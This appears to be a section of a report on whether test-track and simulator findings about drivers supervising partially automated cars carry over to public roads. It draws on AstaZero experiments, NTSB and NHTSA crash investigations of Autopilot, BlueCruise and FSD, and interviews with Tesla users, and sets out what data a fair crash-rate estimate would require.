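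## Do test-track results hold on public roads?

The 28% crash rate at AstaZero is the share of drivers who hit an object once a conflict had begun. The number of crashes on public roads also depends on how often conflicts occur:

crashes per million km = conflicts per million km × share of conflicts that end in a crash

Track experiments can estimate only the share of conflicts that end in a crash. Even that share could be higher or lower in traffic, because drivers respond differently on a track.

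### Which way does each difference push the crash rate?

Researchers can stage a conflict in a simulator or on a track, but on public roads they can only film drivers and wait for one to happen. In the table, "too high" means that conflicts probably end in crashes more often in the experiment than on public roads.

| Difference from a public road | In a simulator | On a track | Probable error in the crash rate |
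|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | No physical danger | Soft objects | Too high |
| Motion cues | Imitated or missing | Real | Too high in simulators |
| Traffic | Simulated | Usually one lead car | Unknown |
| Observer | Usually outside the car | Inside the car | Unknown |
| Length of exposure | Minutes to about an hour | About half an hour | Unknown |
| Phones, alcohol and drugs | Absent unless under test | Absent unless under test | Too low |
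| Time to respond | Short by design | Short by design | Too high |

Pipkorn argues that people may take more risks in a simulator because they know it is one. A test track probably reduces this effect, but does not remove it, because some AstaZero drivers also believed that the test could not hurt them.

Motion matters because a driver waiting for the car to brake can normally feel that it has not. In a simulator without motion, the driver feels no deceleration whether or not the car brakes. Drivers also use the feel of the car to judge how hard they can swerve.

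The absence of traffic on a test track could bias the result either way. An empty lane beside the car makes swerving easy, which lowers the crash rate. But drivers on a road can see the brake lights of several cars ahead, and busy traffic may keep them more alert than an empty track does. The effect of an observer in the car is also uncertain.

Owners use these systems for months or years, while test participants get half an hour. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* cites a long-term study in which drivers took their hands off the wheel more often as they got used to the system. Owners also see more of the system's mistakes, which could teach them to step in sooner. These two effects would bias the 28% in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so nobody can correct it to get a figure for public roads.

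### A road-work zone after automation

Researchers can measure the effect of the setting by comparing similar experiments in a simulator and on a track. Simulator studies had found that people drive worse just after a period of automation, for example by steering late or too sharply. In *Automation Aftereffects* (2022), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues looked for the same effects on the AstaZero test track. They tested unsupervised automation, so their results concern drivers who have resumed control after a request.

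Seventeen Volvo Cars employees followed a robot-controlled car at up to about 70 km/h. They played a game on a tablet while a wizard in the back seat drove. The obstacle was a mock road-work zone of 12 cones, which drivers had to steer through carefully but without an emergency manoeuvre. Each driver met the cones four times: once for practice, once after driving manually, and once each after 4.5 and 14 minutes of automation. The order of the two automated drives varied between participants. The takeover request came five to seven seconds before the lead car revealed the cones, when the driver was 9 to 11 seconds away from them.

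| Mean per condition | Manual | After 4.5 minutes | After 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to automation off | – | 2.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Drivers who needed a second try to switch it off | – | 0 | 4 |
| Start of steering to first cone | 3.0 s | 3.4 s | 3.2 s |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 1.3 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After automation, drivers on the test track steered slightly earlier than in the manual run, whereas the simulator studies had found a delay. Their peak sideways acceleration was about 1.2 times as high as in manual driving, compared with 1.7 times in one earlier simulator study. Another simulator study had found overall accelerations two to three times as high. The average peaks on the track stayed far below 4 m/s², the level at which researchers call a manoeuvre evasive.

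Pipkorn and colleagues caution that the timing of the request may explain these mild results. In the simulator studies they compared, the request and the obstacle appeared together, so the measured delay included the time drivers took to move their hands and feet to the controls. On the track, all drivers had their hands on the wheel and the automation off before the cones appeared, except for three after the long automated drive. The track drivers had also practised with the cones, and the simulator studies typically used speeds above 100 km/h.

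Practice could also have hidden a real aftereffect, because every driver encountered the cones while driving manually before encountering them after automation. To find out how much a simulator exaggerates the aftereffect, researchers would have to run the same procedure in both settings, as Pipkorn and colleagues propose. The closest evidence they cite is Eriksson and colleagues' finding that drivers took 1.4 seconds longer to resume control in a simulator than on a real road. Drivers in that study faced no conflict after the request to resume control, so the difference is in how quickly they got ready to drive, not in how well they avoided a crash.

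Nearly all the drivers in the road-work study had already taken over when the cones appeared, so its results don't contradict the crashes among supervising drivers on the same track.

### Faults that are too dangerous for a track

Some failures are dangerous because of nearby vehicles, which researchers cannot responsibly put on a track. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* covers two such faults. In one, the car runs wide in a bend into the path of oncoming traffic. In the other, it brakes hard for no reason (phantom braking) with a truck behind it. The researchers considered a simulator the only feasible way to test either fault.

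They made the bend realistic by first driving a Volkswagen and a Tesla along a winding country road and recording how the cars left their lane. The cause was a limit on how hard the automation may steer, 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration. A car in a bend of radius *R* needs a sideways acceleration of *v*² ÷ *R*, so the highest speed at which it can follow the simulated bend, with a radius of 190 metres, is

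v = √(3 × 190) = 23.9 m/s

or 86 km/h. Above this speed the car drifts outwards although nothing has broken, and the driver gets no advance warning. When it crossed the centre line in the simulator, an oncoming car was 2.75 seconds away.

One of the 32 drivers was steering manually. The other 31 all entered the oncoming lane and stayed there for an average of 1.9 seconds, or 40 metres. This doesn't necessarily mean they reacted slowly, because they reported recognising the need to act only when the car was close to the line or crossing it, by which time it was too late to stay in the lane. To avoid crossing, they would have had to distrust the car before it visibly went wrong. A driver on a real country road might slow down before such a bend, but these participants had been told to use the system.

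In the phantom-braking test, a car ahead moved into a turning lane, and the automation misidentified it as an obstacle and braked. The driver could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator.

| What the driver did before the car stopped | Drivers |
|---|---|
| Pressed the accelerator | 7 |
| Put a foot on the accelerator without pressing it | 9 |
| Pressed the brake | 7 |
| Did not move their foot | 9 |

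At the simulated deceleration of 5 m/s², a car at 100 km/h takes 5.6 seconds to stop. The seven who pressed the accelerator needed about 1.9 seconds on average, so most of the others probably had enough time but did not know what to do or did not dare to do it. The half of the participants who had read how to override the braking did not do significantly better than the rest.

The result might differ in a real car. A simulator platform can imitate the force of such hard braking only briefly, and a real truck in the mirror would be more frightening than a projected one. These differences could make drivers press the accelerator sooner or freeze, so it is unclear whether they would respond faster or slower than in the simulator.

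Phantom braking also helps explain why cars fail to brake for real obstacles. A carmaker can reduce false alarms by making the car ignore doubtful objects, but the car will then ignore some real ones. Ford made this choice in BlueCruise, a supervised system that allows hands-free driving on certain highways. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), its adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving.

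### What the records of real crashes show

The best-known early crash happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck that was crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Neither the driver nor the car braked. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected force from the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. The Board concluded that he had been inattentive, but no camera filmed him, so we don't know where he was looking in the last seconds.

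By 2024, some cars recorded much more data. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) covers two crashes in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise on drove into stationary cars at night. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact.

**San Antonio, Texas.** On 24 February 2024, the Ford was travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h) when it hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. A camera on the steering column recorded the Ford driver's gaze five times a second. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. He spent most of the remaining time looking at the centre screen, which would have been showing navigation directions.

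The monitoring system nevertheless classified him as attentive. It warned drivers after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, but a forward glance as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the count. He had received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. If he looked up at the second alert, the Honda would still have been about 270 metres ahead in the dark. He later told Ford that he "was definitely paying attention to the road", which illustrates the risk of relying on what drivers say after a crash.

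**Philadelphia, Pennsylvania.** Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in a work zone at 72 mph (117 km/h), killing the drivers of both cars. This time, the system recorded the Ford driver as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds. Anyone using only the gaze log would classify her as a driver who saw the obstacle but failed to respond.

A still image from two seconds before the crash suggests another explanation. It shows the driver facing forward with her eyes open, holding a dark object in front of her. NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone, and that the system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. She was also impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse.

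Her speed left little time for anyone to react. At 72 mph, a car braking at 5.5 m/s² needs about 95 metres to stop, so the driver must start braking while the obstacle is still 2.9 seconds away at that speed. At the work zone's limit of 45 mph (72 km/h), which is close to the speed at AstaZero, the car needs 37 metres, or 1.8 seconds.

In both crashes, as in a cut-out, another car had steered around the obstacle first. In San Antonio, a witness had changed lanes ahead of the Ford to avoid the Honda, 5 to 15 seconds before the crash by her own estimates. In Philadelphia, a car in the same lane as the Ford had swerved around the stationary vehicles shortly before the crash. But no record shows whether either car had hidden the obstacle from the Ford's driver, as the lead car did on the track.

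One driver was looking at a screen and the other probably at a phone, so neither clearly resembles the attentive drivers who crashed at AstaZero. The two drivers' crashes confirm that inattention remains a danger, but they do not show how often attentive drivers fail to act. AstaZero participants had also been told about the objects the car might miss, whereas Ford's manual did not specifically say that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph. Because of this difference in what drivers know, track tests may understate the danger.

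### Tesla's system in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also works away from motorways and requires constant supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is concerned that FSD fails to detect when conditions such as glare, dust or fog have impaired its cameras, and so doesn't warn the driver in time. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect the problem, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. In the further crashes identified through Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

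In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of a defect investigation. The agency estimates that about 3.2 million vehicles could be affected (NHTSA, 2026). Tesla's analysis suggests that an update to the detection system might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA's summary does not include where the drivers were looking, so it cannot be used to tell whether they looked away or looked at the hazard without acting. A third possibility is that they watched the road but could not see the hazard. Glare and fog affect people as well as cameras, so a driver's view may get worse when the car most needs supervision. The track experiments did not test this because drivers had a clear view of the object.

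| Crashes | Evidence about the driver's attention | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Force on the steering wheel | Little involvement, direction of gaze unknown |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Gaze log and one image | Looking away |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Gaze log and one image | Facing forward, probably looking at a phone |
| Nine FSD crashes | None in the published summary | Unknown |

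### The hazards that drivers caught

Crash investigations leave out drivers who intervened in time to prevent a crash. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta (an earlier version of FSD) about when and why they or the system switched the automation off.

Many users described acting before anything had gone wrong. A computer count of key words found 138 mentions of taking over because the driver expected the automation to fail, and 149 mentions of objects and events that it might not handle, such as potholes, debris, parked cars and pedestrians. Bad weather and poor visibility came up 75 times, and sudden braking 25 times. One user could account for several mentions, and several mentions could refer to the same incident.

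The accounts show that some supervising drivers, unlike many of those at AstaZero, take over without waiting to see whether the car will handle the situation. They may have learned to do this because their cars often made mistakes, which would fit Wiggerich's finding that drivers reacted sooner when their car had needed more help with steering. But people who distrust the automation from the start may also intervene more, and interviews cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

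Nordhoff recruited participants through social media and Tesla forums. Their average age was 42, 91% were men, and 30% worked as engineers. Enthusiasts who agree to an online interview about their car may know its weaknesses better than most owners. They can report only the hazards they noticed and remembered, not an obstacle that the car avoided without their seeing it. When a driver took over early, the car might have managed on its own, so an intervention did not necessarily prevent a crash.

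Crash reports are selective in the opposite way, because they include a conflict only if the driver failed to prevent a crash. They are also incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when investigators called. The data its cars transmitted did not directly include signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment. NTSB considers the national data on such crashes unlikely to be complete.

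NHTSA likewise believes that limitations in how Tesla labelled its data could have led to under-reporting. A 2026 letter from the office of Senator Markey, who wants stricter oversight, argues that Tesla's published safety figures omit some of the most serious crashes because the company sometimes receives no data from the car. The letter is political, but a severe impact can destroy a record. NTSB found that one module in the San Antonio car had stored nothing about the crash, and Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power might be why.

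According to Electrek, NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related to the poor-visibility case, and separately investigating 58 in which FSD allegedly broke traffic rules. Such reports can point to a defect, but collecting more of them would not show how often drivers catch it.

### What a fair estimate would need

The missing number is how many similar conflicts ended well. Among conflicts that the automation would not have resolved, the crash rate is

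crashes ÷ (crashes + successful interventions)

The crash reports are consistent with a crash rate of 28%, the same as at AstaZero, but also with a rate of 1%. The rate would be 28% (9 ÷ 32) if drivers had avoided crashing in 23 other events like the nine FSD crashes, and 1% (9 ÷ 900) if they had avoided crashing in 891.

To count successful interventions, analysts would need recordings from before and after drivers braked or steered, and records of what the car had detected and planned. From these they could estimate whether the car would have hit something if the driver had not intervened. Some cases would remain uncertain, and the analysts should report how the result changes if they count or exclude them.

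A precise estimate needs many conflicts. If the true crash rate were 5%, measuring it to within two percentage points would take about

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 460

conflicts. Suppose that one occurs every 100,000 km. Researchers would then need 46 million km of supervised driving, which is out of reach for a few dozen instrumented cars but not for a manufacturer with thousands of customers who agree to share data.

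They would also need to know how far people drove with the automation on, broken down by road type, speed, light and weather. Drivers often choose to use it on easier roads, so a comparison with all manual driving would make the automation look safer than it is. A fairer comparison would use manual driving in the same cars under the same conditions.

Finally, the researchers would need driver-facing video that shows the eyes, hands and anything the driver is holding. Five-second clips would be too short, because many AstaZero drivers showed surprise earlier than that. They would also need video from randomly chosen uneventful moments for comparison. Finding that drivers were looking at a phone in 30% of crashes would suggest a large risk if they normally did so 3% of the time, but none if they normally did so 30% of the time.

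Ford's monitoring module already stores gaze data when an airbag system triggers, the automatic emergency brakes engage or the driver suddenly slows down while BlueCruise is on. It therefore captures some successful interventions, but only those with hard braking. Most of the AstaZero drivers who avoided the object steered without braking, and the module would store no gaze data for a driver who did the same on a motorway.
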